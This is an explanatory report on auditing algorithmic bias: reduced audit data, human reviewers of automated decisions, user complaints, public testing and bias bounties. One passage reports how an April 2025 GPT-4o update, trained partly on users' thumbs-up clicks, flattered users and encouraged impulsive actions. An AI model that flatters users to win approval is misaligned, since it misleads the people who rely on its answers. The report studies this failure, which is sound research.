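Auditors who do receive data often get a reduced version. The data are records of decisions about people, collected to audit a model, and may be separate from the model's training data. A company may send totals instead of individual records, remove columns to protect trade secrets, or replace real people's records with artificial ones to protect their privacy. In *Access Denied*, Zaccour, Binns and Rocher (2025) simulated how such changes affect estimates of the gap between groups.

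The researchers used public datasets on 25,835 people released on parole in the US state of Georgia and 221,702 people on low incomes in New York State. They trained one model to predict reoffending in the first dataset and another to predict public health insurance coverage in the second, setting aside 30% of each dataset for an audit. They first measured the racial gap on the complete audit records, repeating the process over 100 random splits to find the range in which 95% of the estimates fell. Then they degraded the records and counted how many of the new estimates stayed within that range.

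Both models had fairly small racial gaps. To see the effect of a large gap, the researchers also made artificial versions in which 95% of the people with a positive prediction belonged to the disadvantaged group. The table shows the percentage of estimates that stayed within the original range.

| What the auditor receives | Parole, small gap | Parole, large gap | Insurance, small gap | Insurance, large gap |
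|---|---|---|---|---|
| Totals for each group, with moderate random noise | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| A random 30% of the records | 72% | 65% | 70% | 64% |
| A random 3% of the records | 24% | 18% | 23% | 20% |
| Records without the least important input | 93% | 12% | 61% | 51% |
| Records with 1% of key values missing for the disadvantaged group | 95% | 86% | 61% | 49% |
| Records with 20% of key values missing for the disadvantaged group | 4% | under 1% | 24% | under 1% |
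| Artificial records, best of three generators | 7% | under 1% | 7% | under 1% |

The noisy totals did best, although they look like the most restricted form of access. The noise comes from *differential privacy*, a method that changes published figures at random so that nobody can work out whether a particular person is in the data. A setting called ε controls the amount of noise, with smaller values adding more. The typical error in a count is about 1.4/ε people, or about three people with ε at 0.5, as in the table. In a group of 500 with a selection rate near 50%, three people change the rate by 0.6 percentage points. The ordinary margin from sampling (one standard error) is 2.2 points, so the noise hardly matters. With ε at 0.05, the typical error in the same group is 28 people, or 5.7 points, which could easily hide a real gap. Zaccour and colleagues found that such strong protection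 requires samples of more than about 5,000.

Totals can also be used as evidence in a legal dispute. In 2021 the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights investigated the tax authority's algorithm for detecting childcare benefit fraud, using only counts of its correct and incorrect decisions for different groups. The institute couldn't query the model or see its inputs, but its analysis served as evidence of indirect discrimination in proceedings against the government. However, auditors can't tell from totals why a gap exists, and totals cover only the groups that the company chose to count.

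Estimates from small samples are usually right on average but vary a great deal. The parole model labelled Black people as likely to reoffend at a rate seven percentage points higher than White people. In samples of 1,000 people, more than 10% of the estimates showed a higher rate for White people instead, and in samples of 500 about 25% did. From such a sample, an auditor could have reported in good faith that the model was slightly biased against White people.

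Missing columns matter when the auditor has to run the records through the model. If an input is missing, the model's predictions change, and so does the measured gap. In the simulations with a large gap, missing inputs consistently made the gap look smaller. This was partly due to the simulations' design. The researchers had assigned people to groups according to the model's original predictions, so any change in the predictions was bound to weaken the link between predictions and groups. In a real audit, a missing column could make the gap look larger or smaller. The company can avoid the problem by supplying the model's original predictions, since the auditor then doesn't need the inputs to measure the gap.

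Missing values in one group's records are harder to deal with. When they were in the disadvantaged group's records, they made a small true gap between groups look larger and a large one look slightly smaller. An auditor can at least count the missing values in each group to see whether the problem exists.

The percentages in the table overstate some of the damage. With tens of thousands of records, the original range is so narrow that an estimate can fall outside it and still be close to the truth. Zaccour and colleagues found that an auditor with a reasonably large sample and complete records was very unlikely to be wrong about whether a gap existed.

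Artificial records were misleading even by this more forgiving standard. A program creates them by learning the statistical patterns in the real records and inventing people who fit those patterns, but it can lose the relationship between group and outcome that the auditor wants to measure. In records from PrivBayes, a generator designed to protect privacy, the groups always appeared to fare equally, whether the real gap was small or large. The other generators preserved only part of the gap. The consulting company Deloitte and the non-profit Algorithm Audit have presented artificial data as a practical tool for audits. In these simulations, a company could have protected people's privacy far more safely by releasing noisy totals from the real records.

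## Review by people as decisions are made

Audits take time, and most systems keep making decisions in the meantime, so many organisations have people review each recommendation as it is made. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) cite a survey in which only 21% of companies said they rejected job applicants without human review. EU law also requires human oversight of high-risk systems. In *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), the European Data Protection Supervisor calls oversight effective only if it has a tangible, positive effect on outcomes, for example by preventing harm or promoting fairness. Reviewers don't meet that standard if they approve everything or replace the system's bias with their own.

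### What a reviewer needs

To correct an unfair recommendation, a reviewer must notice that something is wrong and have a good reason to prefer their own judgement, such as information the system lacks or a better sense of what ought to count. For example, a benefits officer may know that a claimant missed an appointment because they were in hospital, while the system has only a record of the missed appointment.

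Reviewers must also be free to disagree with the system. Fox Rothschild's *Effective Human Oversight of Automated Decision Making Systems* (2025), a law firm's summary of the Supervisor's advice, lists the authority to act "without fear of repercussions" and access to all the necessary information. Even when an employer allows overrides, a busy reviewer will tend to approve if an override requires a written explanation and an approval requires one click. Reviewers also need time, because someone with a long queue can't look for what is missing from each file.

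A reviewer can also increase the error rate. Suppose a system is wrong in a share *e* of cases, and the reviewer corrects a share *c* of its errors but overturns a share *w* of its correct recommendations. The error rate after review is *e*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *e*)*w*, so review helps only if *ec* is greater than (1 − *e*)*w*. If the system is wrong in 10 of every 100 cases, a reviewer who corrects half of its errors removes five errors, but overturning 6% of the 90 correct recommendations would add 5.4.

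Researchers worry about two habits of reviewers in particular. *Over-reliance*, often called automation bias, means following a system when it is wrong. *Selective overriding* means correcting it more readily for some people than for others, which can widen a gap between groups even while it reduces errors. For example, a lender's model might refuse 10 of every 100 good applicants in one group and 20 of every 100 in another. If a reviewer approves half of these refused applicants in each group, 5 and 10 remain wrongly refused, and the gap falls from 10 to 5. If the reviewer instead approves six from the first group and four from the second, 4 and 16 remain. Total errors still fall from 30 to 20, but the gap grows from 10 to 12.

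Either reviewer could miss the gap, because each refusal could look reasonable on its own. Detecting the gap in the earlier lending example takes about 170 files from each group. A loan officer who kept a tally and reviewed ten files a day, split evenly between the groups, would need 34 working days, or about 168 if only 5% of the files came from group B. Few reviewers keep such a tally, and when several share the work, each sees only a fraction of the decisions.

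### Call workers and faulty scores

*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020), an early field study, gave some grounds for optimism about human review. It examined a child-abuse hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where workers use a risk score to help decide which reports to investigate. A technical fault had made the tool display some wrong scores, and the study compared the displayed scores with the correct ones. The workers had changed their decisions after the county introduced the tool, so they weren't simply ignoring it. But they were less likely to follow a recommendation when the score was wrong, even when overriding it required a supervisor's approval.

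These workers met several of the conditions for useful review. They had heard the caller's account and could look at the family's records, so they could compare the score with other evidence. The fault also affected particular cases, which made some scores inconsistent with the rest of the file. But a bias in the target, such as using cost to represent medical need, distorts scores consistently and may never produce one that looks absurd. The study is good evidence that experienced staff can catch mistakes, but weaker evidence that they can correct discrimination.

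### Reviewers who knew that the system discriminated

The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's research service, ran an experiment that tested directly for discrimination. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2025) describe it in *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* and in a shorter conference paper, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*.

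The researchers first recruited 528 members of the public in Italy and Germany to act as applicants. Each added up numbers for five minutes, which represented work, and decided how much of an invested loan to return to the lender. The researchers used the results to train models that predicted who would do well. The "generic" models used age, education, income, an interview score, gender and nationality. They strongly favoured men and slightly favoured Germans. The "fair" models left out gender and nationality, because the bias-correction software the team tried first couldn't achieve satisfactory results for both at once. These models were "fair" only in a narrow sense, since the remaining inputs could still act as proxies for gender and nationality.

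The researchers then asked 1,411 hiring and banking professionals to choose between two applicants, 12 times each. 460 of the professionals worked without advice, 474 had advice from a fair model and 477 from a generic one. Those with advice saw how the model had graded each characteristic and knew which kind of model it was. The researchers warned the generic group that relying on the model could lead them to discriminate. Each participant's pay depended on how well one of their chosen applicants had performed.

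The warning made no detectable difference. Participants followed the discriminatory advice as often as the fair advice, and afterwards rated the two kinds of model about equally fair. They didn't follow either kind of advice very closely. Even when a model graded one applicant two steps above the other, participants chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, compared with 50% if they had ignored the advice.

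The participants' own biases were of a similar size. Without advice, being a woman instead of a man raised an applicant's chance of selection by 4.2 percentage points, with other characteristics held equal. Coming from a different country than the participant lowered it by 3.5 points. Being Italian also lowered it by 2.8 points, although this effect was not statistically significant. Together, these estimates imply that a German participant would choose an Italian over an otherwise identical German about 44% of the time, and an Italian participant would do so about 51% of the time.

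The gender bias, which had favoured women, disappeared with the fair model, so men gained. The generic model pushed choices further towards men. The conference paper reports an overall bias against women with this model, while the longer report describes the reversal among male participants. The generic model also increased the bias against Italians, especially among Italian participants. The fair model ignored nationality but left German participants' bias against Italians in place. Gaudeul and colleagues show the models' effects in charts without exact figures, so it is hard to say how large each effect was.

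Before choosing, participants stated which types of applicant they preferred, and 60% preferred Germans. Those preferences influenced their choices about equally with and without the model's advice. This counts against the fear that an even-handed model would help prejudiced reviewers discriminate more precisely, but the advice didn't reduce the influence of their preferences either.

Participants had little basis for overriding the advice. Without it, the bank staff chose borrowers who returned 109 units on average, no better than a random choice. With advice, they averaged 110 units using the generic model and 107 using the fair one. Always following the recommendations would have returned 120 units with the generic model and 115 with the fair one. These two figures probably overstate the models' performance, because the models were trained on the same applicants they scored. The task also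 gave the professionals little chance to use their experience, because people don't normally judge job candidates by adding up numbers.

The researchers later interviewed 13 of the participants, who said they could judge individual circumstances better than an AI system. But they wanted clearer guidance on when to override it, and feedback on whether their decisions had been right. The EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) adds that the professionals often put company interests before fairness. Reviewers who do this may not want to reject discriminatory advice, even if they have the authority to.

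### Recruiters at a Danish job portal

The best evidence for live review comes from recruiters at work. In *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, Kaya and Bogers (2026) analyse 58,765 jobs that recruiters handled between April 2023 and July 2025 at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal and Kaya's employer. For each job, a recommender listed 100 candidates from a database of more than 180,000 CVs. The recruiter could look through the list before searching the database or go straight to searching. Recruiters typically contacted about 20 people per job.

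The table shows women's chance of reaching each stage divided by men's, averaged over the 27 months. A ratio of 1 would mean that women and men with a CV available in the database had equal chances.

| | Recommender alone | Recruiters alone | Recruiters who looked at the recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 100 recommended candidates | 0.642 | | |
| Top recommendations, as many as the recruiter contacted | 0.699 | | |
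| CVs viewed in the results | | 0.687 | 0.734 |
| CVs opened | | 0.693 | 0.783 |
| Candidates contacted | | 0.813 | 0.854 |
| Number of jobs | 58,765 | 21,695 | 37,070 |

If recruiters had automatically contacted the top recommendations, women would have been about 70% as likely as men to hear about a job. The figure was 81% when recruiters searched by themselves and 85% when they looked at the recommendations first. In this combined process, it was 79.1% for candidates contacted from the recommended list and 87.6% for those the recruiters found in later searches. Kaya and Bogers conclude that recruiters and recommendations work better together than separately.

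That conclusion is less secure than the finding that recruiters improved on the recommender. Recruiters decided for each job whether to look at the recommendations, partly based on its difficulty and industry, so the jobs where they looked may differ from the jobs where they didn't. The recommender's results suggest that they do. Its top recommendations had a ratio of 0.710 for the jobs where recruiters looked at them and 0.699 over all jobs, which implies roughly 0.68 for the rest. The recommender was thus about 0.03 closer to parity on the jobs where recruiters looked, before any recruiter had intervened. The combination's advantage over recruiters alone is only 0.041 (the paper's text gives 0.063, which doesn't match its table), so much of it could come from differences between the jobs.

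Jobindex also hid candidates' names, photographs, dates of birth and gender, but recruiters still moved the selection towards women. When recruiters worked alone, they were about 18% more likely to contact a woman whose CV they viewed than a man whose CV they viewed (0.813 divided by 0.687). The data are not enough to tell whether recruiters guessed gender from work history and tried to balance their lists, or whether the women whose CVs appeared suited the jobs better.

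The ratios also compare women and men across the whole database, not among people qualified for a particular job. If Jobindex handled many plumbing jobs, contacts would go mostly to men because 85% of the plumbing CVs are theirs. The mix of jobs can't explain the whole gap, since men also had the advantage within 85% of the 87 job categories. In childcare, where women supplied 64% of the CVs, a woman was 0.73 times as likely as a man to be contacted.

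Jobindex tells recruiters to spend less time on each job in busy periods, and Kaya and Bogers suggest this is also a reason why the ratios varied from month to month. They didn't measure the time spent on each candidate, so this is a plausible guess.

### Choosing between equally good candidates

Wilson and colleagues found much heavier reliance on biased advice. They asked 528 people in the United States, recruited online, to choose candidates for 16 occupations. In each trial, participants had four minutes to read a job description and five résumés and pick three people to interview. Two candidates were White men, two were Black, Asian or Hispanic men, and the fifth was an unqualified man included to disguise the study's purpose. The four qualified candidates had résumés of similar quality, with names and student societies that signalled their race.

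Each participant did one trial without advice and one each with neutral, moderately biased and severely biased recommendations. The researchers simulated the AI to control its bias. They based the moderate level on tests of real language models. For example, the moderately biased AI favoured White over Black candidates for high-status jobs about 84% of the time. Other participants saw the same bias in the opposite direction. The severely biased AI recommended candidates of only one race.

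Participants chose White and non-White candidates at similar rates when they had no advice or neutral advice. When the advice was biased, they favoured whichever group the system favoured, up to 90% of the time. The University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025) quotes Kyra Wilson, the lead author, as saying that people accepted the bias "unless bias is obvious". But participants followed the advice only slightly less often when the bias was severe and should have been most obvious.

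The 90% figure is the share of trials in which most of a participant's choices came from the favoured group. Anyone who avoids the unqualified candidate and picks three of the other four must choose two from one group and one from the other. If 90% of participants pick two from the favoured group and 10% pick one, the favoured candidates have a 95% chance of an interview and the others have a 55% chance. The selection ratio is then 0.58, which is a serious disparity but a smaller one than readers might infer from the 90% figure.

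The researchers also tried an implicit association test, a common element of workplace bias training. It times how quickly people sort words or pictures, in this case to measure whether they associate race with social status. Taking the test before screening made participants up to 13% more likely to choose candidates who didn't fit the usual stereotypes for the job. Previous experience with hiring or AI made no clear difference. Participants' opinion of the advice affected how far they followed it, but even some who thought poorly of it could still be influenced by it.

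### Showing reviewers the bias

A system could show reviewers a gap that they can't see in single cases. Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*. They asked 48 people without legal expertise to grant or deny parole to candidates whose criminal histories came from real US records. The researchers had rearranged the data so that race and sex gave no information about reoffending.

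Participants decided some cases alone, some with a recommendation, and some with a recommendation and a chart. The chart showed how strongly the system was biased, against which ethnic group, and which inputs contributed. The recommendations and charts were simulated. The recommendations were right only half the time, so following them was no better than guessing.

Daish and colleagues report that the charts made participants significantly fairer than they were alone. But participants made different numbers of decisions in each condition, which affects the measure of fairness. That measure is the difference between each person's accuracy on Black and White candidates, regardless of which is higher. An unbiased person will still show a difference by chance, and it tends to be larger when they make fewer decisions. If a person is right with probability *p* and decides *n* cases from each group,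 the average difference due to chance is about 0.8 × √(2*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). Participants were right about 60% of the time in all three conditions.

| | Alone | With recommendations | With recommendations and charts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions per participant | 8 | 16 | 32 |
| Reported accuracy gap by race | 26.6 points | 16.7 points | 11.1 points |
| Gap expected by chance | about 28 points | about 20 points | about 14 points |

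Chance alone could therefore produce the whole improvement. The researchers ran a simulation beforehand and judged that the different numbers of decisions would not matter, but the reported gaps are no larger than you would expect from an unbiased group. The experiment doesn't establish that participants were biased to begin with, so it can't show that the charts helped.

The experiment revealed practical problems with the charts. Even after watching an introductory video, participants correctly identified the amount of bias 65% of the time and its direction 60% of the time. They also found the system harder to use, and the charts did not significantly change how often they agreed with its advice. Repeating the experiment with the same number of decisions in each condition would test the idea more fairly.

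### Why the results differ

People improve a system's decisions most easily when they are better at the task than the system. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) summarises a review by Vaccaro and colleagues of 106 experiments. On average, people and AI working together did worse than whichever was better alone. When the people were better than the AI, the combination did better than either, but when the AI was better, the combination usually did worse than the AI alone. The review covered performance in general, but the fairness studies fit the same pattern. Jobindex's recruiters were closer to gender parity than the recommender, and the combination was closest. The Joint Research Centre's participants had their own biases and predicted no better than chance.

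The difficulty of the choice may explain why people followed advice much more in Washington's experiment than in the Commission's. Washington's participants had to choose between equally qualified candidates, so the advice could settle a decision without conflicting with anything in the résumés. In the Commission's experiment, the applicants differed in education, income and other characteristics, and participants had just ranked how much each one mattered to them, so they had reasons, good or bad, to disagree with the model. Real employers face both kinds of decision, and biased advice may do the most damage in close cases, where a reviewer has no obvious reason to object.

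Hiding applicants' group membership can keep reviewers from acting on their own biases. Jobindex's recruiters couldn't act on a dislike of women's names, whereas the Commission's participants saw every applicant's nationality and still preferred applicants of their own. But reviewers who don't know who belongs to which group also can't notice when a system treats one group badly. An employer that hides this information from reviewers should therefore give it to someone else, who can check the combined results for each group.

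Incentives also differed. The Commission paid its participants for choosing applicants who performed well, and they gained nothing by being fair. Jobindex's recruiters were listing 15 to 25 people to contact, so including another woman didn't necessarily mean rejecting a man. It is easier for reviewers to be fair when they give up little by doing so, so the Jobindex results apply less to a lender deciding on one loan or a manager filling one post.

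Telling people that a system may be wrong hasn't reliably made them better at correcting it. The Commission's participants had an explicit warning about discrimination. Recchia and colleagues told participants that an AI model was right most of the time but not always, and let them check its answers online. After checking, participants were more confident in the answers, even when the answers were wrong. In another experiment by the same group, reading arguments for both possible answers helped people when the model was wrong, but didn't improve their accuracy overall. A lender could similarly show the case for approval alongside the case for refusal, though these experiments concerned factual questions, not judgements about people.

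An organisation can't predict from these studies whether its own reviewers will reduce a gap or widen it, so it has to test the reviewers and the system together. The most useful test would randomly assign cases to be reviewed with or without the system's advice, then compare the gap between groups in both sets of decisions and in the system's own recommendations. Jobindex's best result is hard to interpret because recruiters chose when to use its recommender. Amsterdam's welfare pilot left no human decisions for comparison.

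## Reports and corrections from users

A system's users, and the people it makes decisions about, far outnumber its auditors and encounter it in situations that nobody thought to test. They can influence it by complaining about a result or appealing against it, by giving ratings that the developer uses for training, by joining an organised public test, or by looking for faults to win a prize.

### How users tested Twitter's photo cropping

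In September 2020 a Twitter user posted a screenshot of a video call between himself and a colleague with darker skin. Twitter cropped image previews to the part its software predicted people would look at, and the preview of his screenshot showed only him. He swapped the positions of the two faces and got the same result. Thousands of people joined the discussion. One of them put the politicians Mitch McConnell and Barack Obama at opposite ends of a long image, and the preview showed McConnell whichever end he was at. Somebody suggested that McConnell's red tie might be the reason, but the preview still showed him in another test with the two men's ties swapped.

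These were informal matched tests, run mostly by people who had never studied such algorithms. Twitter said it had checked the software for bias before using it. After the publicity, it promised to rely less on the model and give users more control over cropping.

*Everyday Algorithm Auditing* (Shen, DeVos and colleagues, 2021) uses this case to describe how such audits develop. Someone notices a fault in ordinary use and tells others, the group tests possible explanations, and sometimes the company repairs the fault. Many complaints never get that far. In January 2019 another user had noticed that the same software cut off both women's heads, but neither man's, in a picture of two women and two men. Few people joined in, and the complaint led to no change.

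Good evidence doesn't guarantee that users' reports get attention. Small business owners suspected that the review site Yelp was hiding favourable reviews of businesses that refused to buy advertising. They compared notes on Yelp's own forums, and the dispute led to wide publicity and many lawsuits, but they never proved the bias. Guests on Booking.com showed that a hotel given the lowest mark in every category still scored 2.5 out of 10, but they had no way to talk to one another on the site, and their finding got little publicity. Booking.com eventually lowered the minimum score to 1, which Shen and colleagues think was probably an indirect result of the complaints.

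### Complaints, appeals and missing reports

Someone who appeals against a refused loan may get that decision reversed, but the model stays the same. To change the model, somebody has to collect the appeals, notice a pattern, find its cause and persuade the developers to fix it. Dai, Gradu and colleagues (2025), in *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence*, point out that most research on contesting algorithmic decisions considers only the individual's outcome. They propose collecting reports about each system in a database and testing, as the reports arrive, whether any group files more than its share.

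A hypothetical fault shows why the number of reports alone can mislead:

| | Larger group | Smaller group |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 10,000 | 500 |
| Share harmed by the fault | 5% | 20% |
| People harmed | 500 | 100 |
| Reports, if 2% of those harmed file one | 10 | 2 |
| Reports per 1,000 users | 1 | 4 |

A developer who ranks problems by the number of complaints will look at the larger group first, although people in the smaller group are four times as likely to suffer the fault. Dai and colleagues' method would instead compare each group's share of the reports with its share of the users. The smaller group makes up 4.8% of the users but files 16.7% of the reports, a ratio of 3.5. Its members also suffer the fault 3.5 times as often as the average user (20% against 5.7%), so the ratio matches their true disadvantage.

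The two figures agree only because everyone who is harmed is equally likely to report it. Suppose people in the smaller group report only 0.5% of the time, perhaps because the form isn't in their language or they expect no reply. The expected number of reports then falls to one for every 1,000 users, the same as in the larger group, and the records no longer show the disparity.

Dai and colleagues show that a developer can still put a lower bound on a group's relative rate of harm when reporting rates differ. If a group's ratio is at least β, and it files at most *b* times as many reports per harmed person as the population does, then its members suffer harm at least β/*b* times as often as average. With a ratio of 1.75 and a *b* of 1.25, they suffer harm at least 1.4 times as often. The developer has to estimate *b* from something other than the reports. The bound also can't rule out a high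 rate of harm in a group that files few reports, because its members may be harmed without reporting it.

A small number of reports can also mislead by chance. Even if both groups suffered and reported the fault at the same rates, the smaller group would file at least two of the 12 reports about 11% of the time. If 100 people in the smaller group are harmed and each has a 2% chance of reporting it, there is a 13% chance that none of them does. A developer needs many more reports before drawing a conclusion, or should treat the first few as a reason to run an output test. In trials on mortgage decisions and vaccine side effects, Dai and colleagues' method did identify groups already known to fare worse, with a fraction of the data originally used to find the problem.

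People also often can't know that a system treated them worse than others, since rejected applicants see only their own result. Shen and colleagues list an exception, a technology entrepreneur whose Apple Card credit limit was 20 times his wife's, even though they filed joint tax returns and she had the better credit score. Few applicants can make such a comparison. Twitter's users could investigate its image cropping because anyone could see the results and try again with another picture. Someone who suspects a hiring tool of unfairness can't expect an explanation of the result if they apply again under a different name. User reports are therefore likely to reveal an offensive image caption sooner than an unequal approval rate.

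### Ratings that become training data

A user's rating can change a system even if no one reads it. Developers train chatbots to write answers that score highly on one or more *reward signals*, such as the output of a reward model. If the developer uses thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks as a reward signal, the next version of the model will produce more of whatever users gave a thumbs-up.

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, on 24 and 25 April 2025, and began withdrawing it three days later. The updated model flattered users, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward signal based on users' clicks. The company believed that this and other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had kept flattery in check.

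For example, suppose an honest answer scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.5 on user feedback, and a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. If the main signal counts for 80% of the reward, the honest answer wins by 0.74 to 0.66. If the two signals count equally, the flattering answer wins by 0.75 to 0.65, so a change in weighting alone can reward flattery without anyone having decided to do so.

The checks before release had the same weakness as the training. OpenAI gave the new model to a small number of users, and they seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy and released the model because of the users' response. It later called this the wrong decision and promised to block future releases over such concerns, even when the numbers look good.

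Users' feedback had helped to cause the problem, but their reactions after release also helped to alert OpenAI to it within days. The company changed the model's standing instructions on the Sunday night and began a full return to the old version on the Monday, which took about 24 hours. The potential audience was ChatGPT's users, whom OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* put at 500 million a week.

Averaged ratings can hide differences between groups, much as they can hide flattery. Suppose 80% of users approve of a model's answers. An update raises approval to 82% among the 95% of users who speak the majority dialect, and lowers it to 60% among the other 5%. Overall approval rises to 80.9%, so the developer sees an improvement. A click doesn't record who was dissatisfied or why, so a developer who wants to detect the drop has to ask some users for that information and compare the groups.

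### Organised public testing

An organised test can recruit people who would otherwise never file a report and give them something specific to examine. What happens to their findings depends on the organiser. For *Understanding Practices, Challenges, and Opportunities for User-Engaged Algorithm Auditing in Industry Practice*, Deng, Shen and colleagues (2022) interviewed 12 practitioners at nine technology companies that had tried such tests. Some wanted users' evidence to help them argue for fairness work inside their own companies. But they struggled to recruit people with the relevant experience and faced concerns about bad publicity, profit, privacy and legal risk. They also found it hard to turn many people's opinions into a decision, because a majority vote can clear an output that offends only a minority, even when the test is meant to find such outputs.

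For *All Eyes on the Ranker*, Rezk, Di Campli San Vito and colleagues (2026) held three workshops at the University of Glasgow for 21 people, mostly students and others connected with universities. Participants tried two ways of ranking Wikipedia articles, one that matched keywords and one that used a neural network to estimate what a query meant. For "famous doctor", the neural ranker scored a perfect 1 on a standard measure that rewards placing relevant pages near the top, while the keyword ranker scored 0.09. Participants also preferred the neural ranker, but they noticed that the doctors it returned were mostly men and mostly European, and one group wrote, "All dead? All men?"

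This is good evidence that people without technical training can notice a skew that a relevance score doesn't measure. It's weaker evidence that they found something experts would have missed, because experts also have measures of how much exposure each group gets in a ranking, and the researchers didn't report those measures for these results. The organisers had also shown participants a search for "chemist" beforehand, partly to make them think about the lack of women and ethnic minorities in the results.

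The participants were worse at noticing a fault that the researchers had planted. The researchers added the words "relevant", "true" and "Tylenol" to the title and summary of a biography of a woman unconnected with Tylenol, a brand of painkiller. This moved the biography from 17th place into the top five results for "Tylenol". Participants accepted the results until the organisers prompted them several times to look more closely. The neural ranker's earlier success had apparently made them less suspicious, so organisers who want careful scrutiny should probably include known faults and count how many people catch them.

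One researcher in Rezk and colleagues' study sorted the recordings and notes into themes, then discussed them with the others to check the team's interpretation. The team didn't test whether the ranker favoured men across many queries. The search engine existed only for the study, so there was no product to repair. Participants still wanted a way to report harmful results and to see where the articles came from. One participant compared filtering the finished results to "adding tape to fix a problem that occurred much earlier".

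### A crowd that ranked faults found by software

Alexander, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A Crowd-Audited Atlas of Implicit Bias in LLM-Powered Agents*, used software to find possible biases and had the public judge which ones mattered. The researchers took everyday activities from a US government time-use survey and had GPT-5.4 turn each into a scenario with a choice between two reasonable actions. The same model then made each choice in the role of 20 invented people from each group, defined by race, gender or political views. The researchers kept the scenarios in which the groups' choices differed significantly.

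This produced 506 cases. For example, only 25% of the "very conservative" characters completed the census online, while every character with other views did. All the non-binary characters at one event made their own name tags instead of taking printed ones. Across 20 scenarios, Native American and Pacific Islander characters chose formal channels, such as a booking website, 39.9% of the time, compared with 57.4% for White, Black and Asian characters. An agent that assumed its user would avoid formal channels might phone a clinic instead of booking online, leaving the user with no written record if something went wrong.

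Two researchers checked the cases and excluded 29 because the wording revealed which kind of group was being tested or the scenario made no sense. The software had up to four attempts at each of 804 combinations of activity and type of group, with no correction for repeated testing, so up to about 150 cases could have passed by chance if the groups never really differed. Most of the differences must therefore be real features of the model. The researchers also repeated 306 cases on two other companies' models, and the groups came out in broadly the same order more than 92% of the time.

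They then showed 500 US adults, recruited online, pairs of these 306 cases and asked which deserved review more urgently. Across 8,010 choices, participants prioritized decisions with serious consequences and cases where every member of a group behaved identically. The type of activity explained only 6.4% of the variation in priority, so an auditor who examined only hiring and health care would have missed many of the cases people cared about. One participant objected to a scenario at a fishing tournament because it made Native Americans look less sociable than Hispanic people, a concern few auditors would think to test for.

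Participants barely agreed with one another. Two people shown the same pair chose the same case 52.9% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. The participants' combined choices still separated 70 cases from the rest, compared with an average of 17 when the researchers shuffled the answers at random.

Participants also tended to excuse stereotypes they believed. One accepted a result in which women would sound an alarm when a stranger came to the door, while another thought it portrayed women as fearful. Someone else rejected a scenario in which men called their children's carers more often than women did, because "Women are more attentive to children's needs for sure". Cases about gender got the lowest priority overall, and the one about name tags ranked 276th of 306. Alexander and colleagues recommend keeping minority opinions alongside the ranking and recruiting people from the groups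 concerned. They published the cases for developers to use voluntarily when testing new versions of their models.

### Paying for reports

A *bias bounty* borrows from the security industry, where companies pay outsiders who find flaws in their software. Twitter held the first known one in 2021, on the cropping software its users had complained about. *The Current State of AI Bias Bounties* (Kucenko, Dennler and He, 2025) describes the contest. Entrants got the model and the code, and had one week to submit a written explanation of a harm and whatever the judges needed to reproduce it. Four judges scored the entries and split $7,000 among five winners, but the people who had first raised the problem got nothing.

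The contest had little effect on the product because Twitter had already analysed the software and partly retired it. Some entrants had no background in machine learning, and the entries covered many biases beyond race and gender. But the scoring gave more points to harms that affected more people. In the earlier example, an entrant would score more by reporting the larger group's problem, although the smaller group is harmed at four times the rate. The Algorithmic Justice League, a research and campaigning group, objected that such scoring undervalues harms to transgender people.

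Kucenko and colleagues searched for other bounties in November 2024 and found four more programmes, all American. The US Department of Defense offered $24,000 for finding biases in a language model and required no coding. A security professional won by showing, among other things, that the model discriminated against pregnant women and tended to assume that senior officers were men. Most winners of these contests had technical backgrounds. People from a group the system treats badly may also run a risk by taking part, since explaining the harm can mean revealing that they are gay or transgender.

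Twitter remained the only company to have held a public bounty on its own AI product. Other companies may fear that a contest would look like an admission of bias, or that they would have to check many mistaken reports. They may also find that fixing a reported problem requires new data and a new model, which costs far more than the prize.

### A bounty that repairs the model

*An Algorithmic Framework for Bias Bounties* (Globus-Harris, Kearns and Roth, 2022) proposes a bounty in which a program checks each report and repairs the original model. A participant submits a rule that picks out a group, such as self-employed people over 50, and a second model that makes better predictions for that group. Requiring a rule prevents people from submitting a few hand-picked mistakes. The second model proves that better predictions are possible, which may not be true for a group like "blurred photographs".

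The program then tests the submission on *held-out data*, labelled examples that it keeps back to check the models. It measures the group's share of the population, μ, and the reduction in the group's error rate, Δ. If the group makes up 5% of applicants and the new model cuts its error rate from 30% to 20%, then μΔ is 0.05 × 0.10, and the overall error rate would fall by that amount, half a percentage point. The program accepts the submission if μΔ exceeds a threshold.

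To patch the system, the program sends everyone in the group to the new model and everyone else to the old one. Groups overlap, so a later patch for women might undo part of an earlier improvement for self-employed people over 50. After each patch, the program therefore compares the current model with all its earlier versions on every group already patched. If an earlier version did sufficiently better on a group, the program sends that group back to that version.

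The guarantees depend on ε, the smallest reduction in overall error that the program must accept. With high probability, every patch it accepts reduces the overall error by at least ε/2, so it accepts at most 2/ε patches, or 200 if ε is one percentage point. A company that pays in proportion to the improvement also knows the most it could have to pay. At $1,000 for each percentage point of overall error removed, a model that starts with a 28% error rate would cost it at most about $28,000.

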